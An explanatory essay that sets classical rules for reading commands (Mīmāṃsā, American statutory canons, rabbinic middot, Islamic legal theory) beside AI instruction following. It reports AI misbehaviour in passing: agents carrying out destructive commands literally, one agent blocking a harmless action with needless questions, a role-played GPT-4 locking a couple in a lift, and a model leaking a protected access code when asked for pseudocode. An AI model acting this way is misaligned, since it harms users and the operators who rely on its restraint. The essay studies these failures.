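# What classical traditions for interpreting commands offer AI instruction following

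## Why is an instruction hard for an AI model to read?

Instruction following is the ability of an AI model to act on commands in ordinary language, such as "translate this letter", "book that flight" or "never mention the price". Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire this ability in training, and companies now rely on it to run customer service and write software. Before a model can obey a command, it has to work out what the command means, and people who write commands leave more open than they notice. Religious scholars and jurists have faced the same problem for about two thousand years in texts they considered binding, and several of their schools wrote down explicit rules for handling it. A few researchers have begun to ask whether such rules could help AI models.

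### Many authors, one reader

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. It rarely alters the model itself. The developer that trained the model also has wishes about its behavior, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave and whose instructions should count for more. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every message in a conversation carries a label for its source. One label is for tools, which are programs, such as a web browser, whose output returns to the model as more text.

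An agent, which is a model that uses such tools to carry out tasks, has still more to read. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) lists five places from which an agent takes instructions: the system prompt, a configuration file in the project it is working on, the user, the results of its tools, and notes it saved in an earlier session. In one test case, the task is to produce some account data, and each source specifies a different format for the field names (accountId, account_id and so on), so no output can satisfy more than one of them. Qwen3-8B, the model in that example, followed the tool result. When two sources conflicted, at most 2.92% of the replies in the study flagged the problem or hedged.

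It also isn't always obvious which parts of this text are instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes an agent whose system prompt forbids it to share project details with anyone outside the firm. An outsider has emailed to ask when the next model comes out. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the agent only has to report the question, but if the user wants the agent to answer new emails, the same question becomes a request for the release date, which conflicts with the system prompt. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) tells Anthropic's models to treat commands inside emails and web pages as information, not as orders. That helps settle who may give commands, but working out what a command means is a separate problem that arises even when there is only one author.

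### A travel company's four lines

Suppose that a travel company puts a model behind the chat window on its website and gives it this system prompt:

- Answer in English.
- Give refund terms in the customer's own language.
- Do not discuss airlines, hotels and other providers.
- Book the cheapest flight.

A new employee would probably manage with these. Yet it takes only a few ordinary customers to get the model into trouble.

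Two commands conflict when nobody could obey both. Suppose a customer writes in French to ask how she can get her money back. The first line of the company's instructions requires the model to answer her in English, and the second line, about refunds, requires it to answer in French. Most people would read the refund line as an exception to the language line. They would probably be right, but the company didn't write that, so they have supplied a rule about exceptions without noticing.

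Professionals write prompts with the same flaw. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the 1,490-line system prompt that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used in February 2026. A general section tells the model always to use TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list, while the instructions for committing code (recording a batch of changes) tell it never to use TodoWrite. Mason counts four direct contradictions of this sort and infers that the sections were written by different teams or at different times. The commit instructions could be read as an exception, as the refund line is, but the model has to work that out for itself, and it does so silently. Prompts have no equivalent of the checkers that report an error when two parts of an ordinary program contradict each other.

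Instructions from different sources can also conflict. The French customer may ask for the whole conversation in French, which conflicts with the company's first line. Kariyappa and Suh tested nearly this case, using a system prompt that allowed only English and a user who wanted French. They found that one model obeyed the system prompt less and less as the conversation grew longer. Developers try to settle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources to determine whose instruction wins. The ranking doesn't settle the refund question, because both of those lines come from the company.

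A command is ambiguous when its words allow more than one reading. For example, a travel company's ban covering airlines, hotels and "other providers" leaves it unclear whether the model may tell a customer about the bus from the airport into town. "Other providers" could mean any firm that sells travel, which would include the bus company. It could also mean only the firms whose services the travel company resells, which would include the bus company only if the travel company sells bus tickets. Without "airlines" and "hotels" before it, the phrase would also cover insurers and phone networks. A dictionary is little help because "provider" has much the same sense in every reading, and the doubt is about which firms it covers.

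An agent can act immediately on its reading of an ambiguous instruction. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, includes test cases with verbs such as "finalize", which might mean saving the record or something else. The agents picked a reading and acted on it without raising the ambiguity. Sometimes they picked the less risky reading, which the study calls "safety-by-luck". In two other cases the verb was destructive, and the agents carried it out literally.

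A gap is something that the reader needs and the author left unstated. For example, "book the cheapest flight" specifies neither a date nor a limit on stopovers, and no interpretation of the words can supply them. The model cannot book anything without a date. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks to see how agents cope, uses the label "outcome-critical" for omissions like this, which make agents fail consistently. The missing limit on stopovers is harder to notice because the model can still book a flight, and the customer may end up changing planes three times to save eleven euros without anyone realizing that the instruction was incomplete.

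OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives an example of a model handling a gap in an instruction well. A user asks it to book a business trip to London and supplies the dates, the departure airport and the area for the hotel, but doesn't mention a budget or non-stop flights. Before booking, the model writes back that it will assume non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, and asks whether that is right.

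Writers on AI do not all use these terms the same way. *LHAW* separates ambiguity from missing information, roughly as above. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses "underspecification" for any request that the available information does not narrow to a single reading, whatever the cause. This broader definition has the merit of making the fault depend on context. For example, "Book the cheapest flight" is not missing a date if the customer has already given one.

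A model can ask for clarification when a request is incomplete. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' replies to such requests by whether they ask a question, state an assumption and carry on, or show no sign of having noticed. Noticing may not be the main obstacle, since *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but seldom raise the ambiguity themselves. Too many questions are also a nuisance. In one *AgentAbstain* case, an agent blocked a harmless action by asking for clarification it did not need.

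In the travel company's case, the customer can supply a date, but she cannot tell the model what the company meant by "other providers", because she did not write the phrase and probably cannot see it. Anthropic notes that companies in this position are often not following the conversation. The model therefore usually has to interpret the system prompt without being able to ask the people who wrote it.

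### When the words are clear

An instruction may have none of these faults and still produce a result its author would not want. A customer with a connection in Frankfurt asks whether a strike at another airline will affect it. The third line plainly covers this question, because it is about another airline. If the company wrote the line to stop the model from promoting rivals or criticising suppliers, refusing to discuss the strike does not serve that purpose and may leave the customer stranded. Read literally, the line would even prevent the model from telling her which carrier she is booked on.

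The model cannot simply follow the instruction's purpose, because the purpose is unclear. Anthropic's constitution discusses a very similar instruction, in which an airline tells its customer-service model not to talk about the weather even if customers ask. It suggests that a new employee would guess that the airline does not want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays. The travel company may have had the same worry. If so, the strike question is exactly the kind its instruction was meant to exclude, and a model that answered it "in the spirit of the instruction" would defeat the instruction's purpose.

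Better drafting would have helped the travel company. In OpenAI's example of a shop called Acme, the system prompt tells the model not to bring up other stores unprompted and, if a customer asks about them, to steer the conversation back to Acme's products without disparaging the other stores. The travel company's prompt didn't account for a customer who asks, and no drafter anticipates every customer.

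An AI model can take an instruction too literally or too liberally. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and may well want several, so a model that offers only one has taken the request too literally. Another user asks for help with the flow of an essay, and a model that rewrites the argument has taken the request too liberally.

### Misreading and refusing

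These difficulties differ from understanding an order and declining it. Suppose the travel company told its model to inform customers, falsely, that they have no right to a refund. The order contains no conflict, gap or ambiguity, so the model would know what the company wanted and would have to decide whether to do it. Anthropic allows companies to restrict what its models do for users, but not to turn the models against those users' basic interests. It also says that a model may act as a "conscientious objector" even towards Anthropic.

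OpenAI makes a similar distinction. A model that deletes every file when a user says "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task. One that gives the wrong dose of a medicine may have understood the task but carried it out badly. If a model helps someone plan an attack, its fault is that it obeyed. These failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Kariyappa and Suh report on a model that was told never to reveal an access code. A user asked it to describe its system instructions in pseudocode, a rough outline of a program. The model's reasoning correctly stated that the answer must not contain the code, but the answer contained it anyway. Rules of interpretation can only help when a model misreads an instruction, and this model had read its instruction correctly.

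### The couple in the lift

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which interpreting instructions went badly. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, played a lift operator bound by the three laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov introduced in 1942. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

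The prompt then described a previous passenger who had spoken of a deadly epidemic and a government order that everyone stay indoors and remain where they were. A couple, apparently unaware of this, stepped in and insisted on going down to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. When later told that some time had passed, it let them out on the ground that further confinement risked doing more harm than good.

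The lift and the couple existed only in the prompt, and a single dialogue with an old model is no evidence of how often models behave this way. The example is still instructive because Asimov's laws are already ranked. The second law yields to the first, so the model had a rule for deciding which law wins. But the couple's order conflicts with the first law only if a ride to the lobby counts as harm, and the laws do not define harm. If being locked in a lift is also a harm, the first law gives reasons both to obey the order and to refuse it. The laws also set no standard for how sure a robot must be of a danger before it acts, and in this story the claim of danger came from a passenger who had since left. The three short laws therefore left room for conflict, gap and ambiguity, and GPT-4 reversed its decision while the laws stayed the same. He et al. conclude that compliance depends on how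 a reader interprets a rule in context as well as on the rule's text.

Courts have long faced this problem, and they limit the reader's freedom with presumptions called canons. He and colleagues took a set of canons from *Reading Law*, a handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, and tested them on AI models. Under one canon, a specific provision prevails over a general one, so the French customer would get her refund terms in French. Another bars readers from filling gaps in the text, which would put her on the flight with three stopovers. A third gives words their everyday meaning, but it is unclear how that would settle the bus example.

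Long before American judges did this work, scholars of the Mīmāṃsā school in India drew up rules for reading the ritual commands of the Vedas, and rabbis drew up rules for reading the Torah. Like the judges, they had to reach a decision about a text with no author there to explain it. Which of these rules would help a model with the travel company's four lines, and which make sense only when the author is a god or a legislature?

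## Which traditions made rules for reading commands, and what did they assume?

Mīmāṃsā scholars held that the Vedas, the oldest sacred texts of Hinduism, had no author, human or divine, so in their view a command could be binding without a god or a legislature behind it. American judges treat a statute as the work of an elected assembly, and the rabbis treated the Torah as the word of God. These beliefs about authorship shaped each tradition's rules. A reader who thinks the author never repeats himself will look for a second meaning in every repetition, but may let it pass if he thinks a hurried committee wrote the text.

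### Commands without a commander

The Vedas include hymns, myths and philosophical dialogues, but Mīmāṃsā scholars concentrated on the Brāhmaṇas, the texts that contain the commands for sacrifices. In *Elisa Freschi on Mimamsa*, an interview on the podcast History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps, the Sanskrit scholar Elisa Freschi explains that these commands are scattered among mythical digressions, so readers had to work out which sentences were commands and which ritual each one belonged to. Another group of texts, the Śrautasūtras, dealt with practical details, such as how many spoons of butter a rite needed. Mīmāṃsā scholars wanted general rules for reading and an account of why anyone should trust the text.

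The school's founding work is the *Mīmāṃsā Sūtra*, a collection of very short aphorisms that tradition ascribes to Jaimini. *Deontic Paradoxes in Mīmāṃsā Logics* (van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues, 2022) dates it to about 250 BCE, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila* places Jaimini near the start of the first millennium CE. Many of the aphorisms make sense only with a commentary, and the earliest complete one that survives is Śabara's, from about 400 CE or a little later. Around the seventh century Kumārila and Prabhākara wrote rival interpretations of Śabara, and each founded a sub-school. In the eighth century Maṇḍana reworked Kumārila's side of the tradition. The school remained active until the twentieth century.

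Mīmāṃsā authors usually wrote their books as staged debates, in which speakers propose readings of a Vedic passage and defend them with general maxims (nyāyas). None of these authors opened with a list of rules. A vivid phrase may obscure the maxim, as in one that Van Berkel and colleagues quote: "The prescription takes care of its fulfilment, like a master of their servants." Modern scholars have to extract the rule from the case in which an author used it, so any numbered list of Mīmāṃsā rules is largely a recent reconstruction.

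Mīmāṃsā authors saw no reason to think that the world had ever begun, and so no reason to look for a time when the Vedas first appeared. Their claim that nobody wrote the Vedas rests on this view, which was unusual even in ancient India. According to *Origin Of Mimamsa As A School Of Thought A Hypothesis*, earlier Vedic Brahmins believed that the world had a beginning, and the other schools that denied one believed that it was periodically destroyed and re-created.

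Kumārila argued that honest transmission does not make a text reliable if its starting point is unreliable. He compared such a text to information about colours passed along a chain of truthful blind people. This suggests what the school stood to gain from the idea that a text never had an author, since there would then be no first person in the chain to have got it wrong.

Mīmāṃsā scholars regarded the Vedic commands as eternal and immutable, with no author whose intentions a reader could consult. They could not explain a command as the will of God, so they had to ask whether the sentence itself exerts some force, perhaps through the ending of the verb. They also could not apply the later-in-time rule, under which the more recent of two conflicting commands prevails, because no Vedic command was more recent than another.

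The school also treated the Vedas as authoritative about what people ought to do, not about what is the case, according to an interview in 3:16 AM, an online philosophy magazine. It reasoned, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that perception reveals only what is present, whereas the good that a ritual brings about always lies in the future, so people can learn of it only through language.

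Mīmāṃsā authors agreed that the Vedas were consistent. When two commands seemed to conflict, they concluded that someone had misread at least one of them, and they looked for the maxim that would resolve the conflict. They also assumed that no command was pointless. *Hermeneutic principles in Mīmāṃsā*, a list Freschi compiled for a blog on Indian philosophy, puts this principle first. If a sentence looked like a command but would be meaningless as one, they read it as praise instead. If a command seemed to repeat an earlier one, they concluded that it must add something, perhaps by increasing the value of the sacrifice.

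One reader of the blog objected that Mīmāṃsā authors had assumed the principle that no passage is meaningless rather than working it out themselves. If readers brought this belief to the Vedas, anyone who applies it to another text needs a separate reason to think that every sentence there serves a purpose.

### Where one command ends

Before applying any maxim, the reader has to know where one command stops and the next begins. Keith notes in *Karma Mimansa* that the mantras, the formulas that priests recited, came down in long paragraphs with no obvious dividing marks. Mīmāṃsā holds that words belong together if they express a single idea when united and none when separated. Prabhākara spoke of a single purpose instead of a single idea. A reader may sometimes split what looks like one sentence into several, as long as each part has its own idea.

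A command must also require something new, and only one thing. For example, the travel company's second line, "Give refund terms in the customer's own language", could require the model to volunteer refund terms to every customer, or it could settle only which language the model uses when customers ask for them. If another instruction already told the model to explain refunds, a Mīmāṃsā reader would say that this line adds only the requirement about language.

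### Fixed, occasional and elective duties

Mīmāṃsā authors sorted positive commands by when they bind. A fixed duty (nitya) applies every day. An occasional duty (naimittika) applies when something happens, such as the birth of a son. An elective duty (kāmya), such as the sacrifice for rain, applies only to someone who wants its result. The travel company's prompt contains rough equivalents of all three: the model must always answer in English, must use the customer's language when refunds come up, and must book a flight only if the customer wants one. On the common Mīmāṃsā view, nobody may omit a fixed or occasional sacrifice, but a person who skips an elective one only goes without the result.

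Each duty also has conditions of eligibility (adhikāra). The person must belong to the right class of beings, be able to perform the act, and want its result. Freschi gives the example of women, who could desire the results of sacrifices and so qualified in principle, but owned no property and had no cows to offer the priests.

The role of desire divided the school. Its standard example was the sentence "the one who desires heaven should sacrifice". This sentence does not occur in that form in the surviving Vedas, and Mīmāṃsā authors seem to have abstracted it from messier passages. Kataoka, in *The Evolution of Bhāvanā and Niyoga*, relates the later quarrel to an early one between Jaimini and Bādari, another authority cited in the *Mīmāṃsā Sūtra*. Bādari took the sentence to mean that one should perform a sacrifice, making the sacrifice itself the thing to accomplish. Jaimini held that the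 thing to accomplish was heaven and that the sacrifice was the means.

Kumārila argued that nobody does anything without wanting some result. Even someone who claims to act out of pure devotion wants to please God. He mocked the Buddhists by asking why the Buddha started teaching if he had no desires left. For Prabhākara, the mention of desire in a command only identifies the person who has the duty, and that person should sacrifice because the Veda commands it. If someone who wants rain does not sacrifice, on the common view he loses only his chance of rain, while Prabhākara would say that he has failed in a duty. Maṇḍana reduced every command to a statement that some action is the means to some result.

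Mīmāṃsā authors treated prohibitions as a separate category from obligations because the two have different consequences. A person who fulfils an obligation gains a result, which they miss if they violate it. Respecting a prohibition brings no gain, but breaking it incurs a sanction, typically bad karma. These authors therefore did not read "do not lie" as "you are obliged not to lie". Some prohibitions, such as "don't kill", apply throughout a person's life, while others apply only during a sacrifice.

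Van Berkel and colleagues use lying to illustrate the difference between respecting a ban and fulfilling an obligation. A person can respect a ban on lying without thinking about it, for instance while asleep. To fulfil an obligation not to lie, he must resolve not to lie, and this mental act earns the result.

The intended scope of the rules is uncertain. Van Berkel and his co-authors, including Freschi, describe the maxims as meant for any text about duties. But in the discussion under her blog post, Freschi says she is not sure that Śabara intended his principles for anything except the Vedas, though she thinks Kumārila and Prabhākara clearly tried to go further. Scholars in many other fields did adopt the maxims, and Indian jurists still use them.

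### A legislature of many minds

American courts interpret commands written by many people, who are often still alive and able to reply. Statutory construction means deciding what a law requires in a particular dispute, and the canons that He and colleagues tried on AI models come from the American version of this practice. A judge can't decline a case because the statute is obscure, as the Supreme Court said in 1821. However, *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide written for the US Congress, cites a recent hearing at which a justice called one provision "gibberish" and asked whether a court may ever conclude that such a text means nothing. Once a court settles on a reading, that reading generally stands unless Congress amends the law.

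Most judges now see themselves as faithful agents of the legislature. In the early United States, though, many judges believed in natural law, a set of correct principles that existed before any statute, and felt entitled to correct statutes that fell short of them. In the early twentieth century, the legal realists argued that judges sometimes make law while claiming to find it. Many lawyers responded by insisting that Congress makes the law and courts only interpret it. A minority concluded instead that judges who make law should admit it and try to make good law.

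It is hard to tell what a faithful agent of Congress should be faithful to, because the 535 voting members may support the same bill for different reasons, and often none of them had thought about the case before the court. Purposivists and textualists both accept this, so they look for an objective intention, one that a reasonable person would infer. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve, and they consider the problem that prompted the law and the records of its passage, such as committee reports. Textualists ask what a reasonable speaker of English would convey with the words, and many of them decline to use those records in most circumstances.

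The two positions led to opposite conclusions in a 2006 case about the education of children with disabilities. A student's parents had won a suit against a school district and wanted the district to pay for an expert who had helped them. The statute allowed "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". Justice Alito, writing for the majority, found that those words did not hint at experts, and thought the text clear enough to outweigh any argument from the law's goals. Justice Breyer, dissenting, conceded that his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but thought it "legislatively the more likely", because the record showed that Congress meant to include experts and because the law existed to guarantee these children a good education.

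Textualists argue that legislators voted only on the text, and that a judge who tidies up an awkward phrase may undo the compromise that produced it. They also suspect that a judge who looks for an unexpressed purpose will find his own. Purposivists take a more generous view of the legislature. Two of their leading theorists, Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, presumed that it consists of "reasonable men pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", unless the text unmistakably shows otherwise. Purposivists also argue that Congress makes its purposes known through committee reports as well as the text, and that evidence of purpose can restrain a judge more than the text alone does.

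Few judges are pure examples of either type. Justice Kagan said in 2015 that "we're all textualists now". In a 2022 dissent she wrote that she had apparently been wrong, and that the Court was textualist only when that suited it.

Judges of both persuasions use canons. The linguistic canons, which Brannon calls semantic, reflect how people ordinarily write. One applies a qualifying phrase at the end of a list only to the last item. The substantive canons favour particular outcomes. Under the rule of lenity, a court reads an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Under the canon of constitutional avoidance, if one reading would raise serious doubt about whether the statute is constitutional, the court looks for another that is "fairly possible".

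In a 2014 case, avoidance led the Supreme Court far from the plain words of a statute. After learning that her husband had made her friend pregnant, a woman put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. Federal law made it a crime to use "any chemical weapon", and the Court acknowledged that this language could cover what she had done. But it read the statute to exclude purely local crimes, because the broader reading would have intruded on powers that belong to the states. The Court's reading came from a view about how the country divides power, not from English usage. Judges who do not share such a view, or who see less doubt in the text, tend to resist the avoidance canon.

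Courts also presume, though not strictly, that Congress gave every word some effect. The Supreme Court remarked in 2020 that redundancies are common in statutes, sometimes because Congress wants to be doubly sure and sometimes because it has overlooked something. Mīmāṃsā scholars could not have attributed an apparent flaw in the Vedas to a careless drafter. Judges generally expect a term to keep the same meaning throughout one statute, but more readily accept that its meaning may differ between two statutes.

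### An author who wastes no word

The rabbis believed that God was the author of the text they interpreted, and they made explicit lists of rules for interpreting it from an early date. Hillel, a Babylonian-born teacher in the time of King Herod, presented the first list, which contained seven rules, or middot. They include the argument from a lesser case to a greater one, the analogy between two passages that share an expression, and a rule for general statements followed by a specific one.

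Hillel probably did not invent these methods of interpretation. In John's Gospel, Jesus argues that if circumcision is lawful on the Sabbath, healing must be too, an argument from the lesser case to the greater. *The Origins and Worldwide Significance of Judaic Hermeneutics* (2025) treats such passages as evidence that the methods were already widespread in the first century. The article also suggests that Jewish scholars learned some of them in Babylonia, where cuneiform commentaries use similar techniques, but this resemblance is weak evidence about who learned from whom.

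Rabbi Ishmael (c. 70–135 CE) expanded the list of rules to thirteen. His version became standard and is still part of the morning service in the Jewish prayer book, although My Jewish Learning's *Hermeneutics (Drash)* doubts that the average worshipper has any idea what it means. Later in the second century, Rabbi Eliezer ben Yose drew up thirty-two rules, mainly for stories and moral teaching.

Rabbi Akiva, Ishmael's contemporary, taught that nothing in Scripture is superfluous, so even a minor variation in wording could yield an additional law. Ishmael was more restrained. Tradition credits his school with the saying that the Torah speaks in human language, which allows some repetitions to be idiom. Both men believed that Scripture had a perfect author, but they disagreed about how much a reader may infer from a seemingly redundant word.

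### Finding law, making it or defending it

Modern scholars disagree about how the rabbis understood these rules. The rabbis may have believed that the rules conveyed the true meaning of the Torah's text, so that the laws came from it. Or they may have already known the laws, from tradition or their own reasoning, and used the rules to show that those laws had a basis in the Torah. According to My Jewish Learning, the answer probably varies. The rabbis often seem to have felt bound by their exegesis, but where it is very far-fetched, they probably knew that it was not the real source of the law.

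In *The Logical Status of the Hermeneutical Methods*, Abraham contrasts the views of the fourteenth-century philosopher Gersonides and the great twelfth-century jurist Maimonides on the middot. Gersonides thought that the rabbis had received the laws by tradition and attached them to verses as hints, because the middot were too loose to establish the laws themselves. He wrote that such inferences could be used to overturn every law in the Torah and even to declare a creeping creature pure. If he was right, the middot are of little use to a reader who does not already know the answer.

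Maimonides held that the Great Court of each generation may derive new law using the thirteen rules, and may depart from what an earlier court derived. He compared deriving law to drawing branches from roots. He classed the resulting laws as "words of the scribes", and commentators disagree about whether this makes them Torah law or only rabbinic law.

One can also see the rules as the key to a cipher. On this view, God gave Moses the key at Sinai together with the text, and whoever applies it discovers laws that were in the Torah all along. The rules could then be as arbitrary as a cipher. Abraham finds a hint of this view in Maimonides too, but is troubled by it because he sees no reason for God to create something arbitrary.

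Abraham argues that rules which create law must give a single answer, and that they look vague only because people no longer know how to use them. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of how the rules work. Following a modern rabbi whom he calls HaNazir, he treats many of them as forms of analogy, and analogy depends on the reader's sense of which resemblances matter. If one frog is green, another may well be green too, but if one frog is three centimetres long, that is no reason to think others are exactly that length. The rule doesn't specify which property to carry over, so the reader has to judge.

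Van Berkel and colleagues argue that Talmudic reasoning depends on a rabbi who applies it, whereas the Mīmāṃsā maxims work independently of any authority. But Kumārila, Prabhākara and Maṇḍana all accepted Jaimini and Śabara and still interpreted the same commands differently. Their school had no court that could settle the disagreement, and the sub-schools continued side by side.

### A theory of the imperative

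Muslim jurists developed a theory of commands as part of uṣūl al-fiqh, the study of how to derive law from its sources. The earliest major surviving work in the field is the *Risāla* of al-Shāfiʿī (d. 820). Later manuals usually include a chapter on what a bare imperative such as "do this" means when nothing else indicates its force. Most jurists held that it creates an obligation, while others thought that it only recommends the act, or that the reader should suspend judgement until there is further evidence. They also debated whether one performance is enough and whether the person must act at once. Context could change the answer. The Qur'an forbids pilgrims to hunt and then, in the imperative, tells them to hunt once they have left the consecrated state. Jurists commonly read this as lifting the ban, not as requiring pilgrims to hunt. A travel company that tells a model to "book the cheapest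 flight" raises similar questions, since the instruction doesn't specify whether the model should book at once or whether the order also covers the customer's next trip.

### Four sets of assumptions

Each cell gives the usual view within a tradition, and most of these views had dissenters.

| Tradition | Who commands? | Is the corpus consistent? | Can words be redundant? | Who decides when readers differ? |
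|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mīmāṃsā | Nobody: the Vedas have no author | Yes, and any conflict is a misreading | No: a repetition must add something | No official body; scholars argue from shared maxims |
| Statutory construction | A legislature with many members | Presumably, within one statute more than between several | Presumably not, but courts admit exceptions | Courts, unless the legislature amends the law |
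| Rabbinic interpretation | God | Yes, and the reader must reconcile verses that seem to clash | No for Akiva; sometimes for Ishmael | For Maimonides, the Great Court of each generation |
| Islamic legal theory | God, in the Qur'an and through the Prophet | Yes, though a later command may repeal an earlier one | Presumably not | Qualified jurists, whose consensus binds where it exists |

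## When two commands conflict, which one gives way?

Often neither command has to give way. Mīmāṃsā scholars, judges and rabbis all look first for a reading that lets both commands stand, and only then ask which is stronger. *Mimamsa interpretation of Vedic Injunctions (Vidhi)* (Debnath, 2018) lists among the axioms of Mīmāṃsā the rule that readers should not presume a contradiction between sentences they can reconcile. American judges avoid reading one provision of a statute in a way that clashes with another. Reish Lakish, a third-century rabbi, advised anyone caught between a positive command and a prohibition to obey both if he could.

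In the Book of Numbers, Moses goes into the tent of meeting to speak with God, but in Exodus he cannot go in. The verse in Exodus adds that a cloud had settled on the tent, so the rabbis concluded that Moses stayed outside while the cloud was there and went in once it lifted. Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, includes this among the worked examples of Rabbi Ishmael's thirteen rules. The two verses describe events, but the method also works for commands if the reader can find a circumstance that determines when each command applies.

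### Where the "not" belongs

Mīmāṃsā authors looked for that circumstance in the grammar. *When Texts Clash*, a study of conflicting Vedic commands, discusses Śabara's treatment of a dispute about the words *ye yajāmahe*. According to one Vedic sentence, priests say these words at sacrifices, but according to another, the priest does not say them at the after-offerings, which follow the main offerings of the full-moon and new-moon rites. The after-offerings are sacrifices too, so it seems he must both say the words and omit them.

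Śabara presents the problem as a debate. One speaker argues that both sentences have the authority of the Veda, so the rite must succeed with or without the words, and the priest may choose. Another objects that a prohibition is stronger than a prescription, because it presupposes something to prohibit and is aimed at it. When people say "don't eat poison" or "don't hold out a finger to a snake", nobody thinks they are offering a choice. The first speaker has a good answer, which is that anyone can see what poison does and so can tell which course is better, but nobody can see what good or harm comes from saying *ye yajāmahe*. The reader therefore has only the two sentences to go on, and either could presuppose the other.

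Śabara's own solution is to read the "not" with "after-offerings" instead of with the verb. Read with the verb, it would prohibit the priest from saying the words at the after-offerings. Śabara's reading reduces the second sentence to a fragment, "not at the after-offerings", which needs the earlier command to complete it. Together they make a single command to say *ye yajāmahe* at all sacrifices other than the after-offerings. Mīmāṃsā authors call this an exclusion (paryudāsa), and it resolves the conflict because no prohibition remains.

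Śabara treated almsgiving in the same way. One Vedic command is to give alms every day. According to another Vedic sentence, a man who has been initiated for a soma sacrifice does not give, make fire offerings or cook. Śabara read the second sentence as part of the first, so the command requires a man to give alms every day when he is not an initiate. On this reading, the duty never applied to the initiate, so no stronger duty is needed to override it.

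This works only if the narrower command is the negative one. The Vedas also forbid harming any living being yet command the sacrifice of an animal in certain rites, and here the negative command is broader. Mīmāṃsā authors generally let the command to sacrifice prevail within the rite and applied the ban on harm everywhere else. They were following the specificity rule, under which a narrower command prevails over a broader one within its own scope. (The Śyena, a sacrifice meant to harm the performer's enemies, caused a longer controversy, which *Understanding Prescriptive Texts*, by Freschi, Ciabattoni and colleagues, takes as its test case.) The initiate follows the negative command and the priest with the animal follows the positive one because, in each case, that command is the narrower of the two.

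Sometimes Śabara denied that one of the sentences was a command. One passage allows gruel made from wild sesame or another wild plant as the daily fire offering. It then reports an opinion that these are not an offering, and that one should offer milk. Śabara took only the sentence about milk as a command, and read the remarks for and against gruel as a way of recommending milk.

Mīmāṃsā authors could also rank the two sentences. Debnath reports that the reader must adjust or disregard a subordinate provision that contradicts the principal one. According to Freschi and colleagues, what a prescription states directly outweighs what a reader infers from its context. Neither test helps if both sentences are direct and concern the same point.

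### Option and its faults

None of these methods resolves the conflict over the ṣoḍaśin cup. In one sentence the priest takes this cup at the Atirātra, a type of soma sacrifice, and in another he does not take it there. Neither sentence is narrower, and moving the "not" would only produce a command to take the cup at the Atirātra except at the Atirātra. So the priest may do either, a freedom called option (vikalpa). Once he has chosen, he keeps to his choice for the whole performance.

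Śabara considered it improper to let the priest choose between two conflicting commands, and allowed this only where no other reading gave both sentences a meaning. Whichever command the priest follows, the other is pointless on that occasion, though no Vedic command was supposed to be pointless. While he follows one, he also has to treat the other as misleading, even though both are authoritative.

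Later authors counted eight faults in option. Debnath mentions the number and adds that the school accepted option anyway because it had no alternative. The count makes sense if a priest takes the cup at one sacrifice and leaves it at the next. At the first, he sets aside the prohibition's authority and treats the prohibition as invalid, though nothing had shown that it was. At the second, he restores that authority and stops treating the prohibition as invalid. Those are four faults, and the same four apply to the command to take the cup when he leaves it. The complaint is that a reader who uses option has to keep changing his mind about which sentences count.

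Franklin Edgerton, who translated a Mīmāṃsā handbook in 1929, could not find either sentence about the cup as quoted, but he thought it clear that different authorities had prescribed the Atirātra with the cup and without it. A historian would probably conclude that priests had two customs. Mīmāṃsā scholars could not explain the conflict that way because they held that the texts had no author. Someone reading a system prompt can, as Mason did with Claude Code's.

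### Rank, scope and date

If two conflicting laws come from sources of different rank, courts follow the higher source. In 1803 William Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order the government to deliver his commission as a justice of the peace. An act of 1789 appeared to let him start such a case in the Supreme Court, but the Constitution did not. The Court refused to apply the act, even though it was newer and more detailed than the Constitution on this point. Courts therefore settle rank before they consider scope or date.

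Between laws of equal rank, judges usually start with the specificity rule. In a 1976 case that Brannon cites, Clarence Brown, a federal employee, believed his agency had denied him promotion because he was black. A 1972 law gave federal workers a detailed procedure for such complaints, including a deadline for going to court. Brown missed the deadline and tried to rely on older, more general civil rights laws as well. The Supreme Court held that the detailed procedure was his only route. The deadline would have meant very little if employees could have avoided it by citing a broader law.

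Under the later-in-time rule, the more recent of two equal commands prevails. The rule follows from a principle the Supreme Court stated in 1810, that one legislature cannot limit the powers of the next. Each legislature must therefore be able to undo what the last one did. It can repeal an old law openly, but it may also pass a law that conflicts with an old one without mentioning it. Courts presume that such a law repeals nothing, unless the two laws cannot be reconciled or the new law covers the whole subject and its makers clearly meant it as a replacement. If the laws cannot be reconciled, the older one gives way only as far as they conflict.

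The Supreme Court found a conflict of this kind in 1975. Stock exchanges had fixed the commissions their brokers charged, which looked like a breach of the 1890 antitrust law. But a 1934 law had given a federal agency the power to supervise those rates, and the Court held that the agency could not do its job if the antitrust law applied to them too. The 1934 law was both narrower and newer, so scope and date both favoured it.

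Muslim jurists applied the later-in-time rule to the Qur'an, where date was often the only way to decide between conflicting verses. One verse requires a widow to wait four months and ten days before she remarries. Another provides for her to be maintained in her husband's house for a year. Most jurists held that the shorter period had replaced the longer one, although it comes a few verses earlier in the book. They relied on reports about the order of revelation because they could not infer it from the order of the text.

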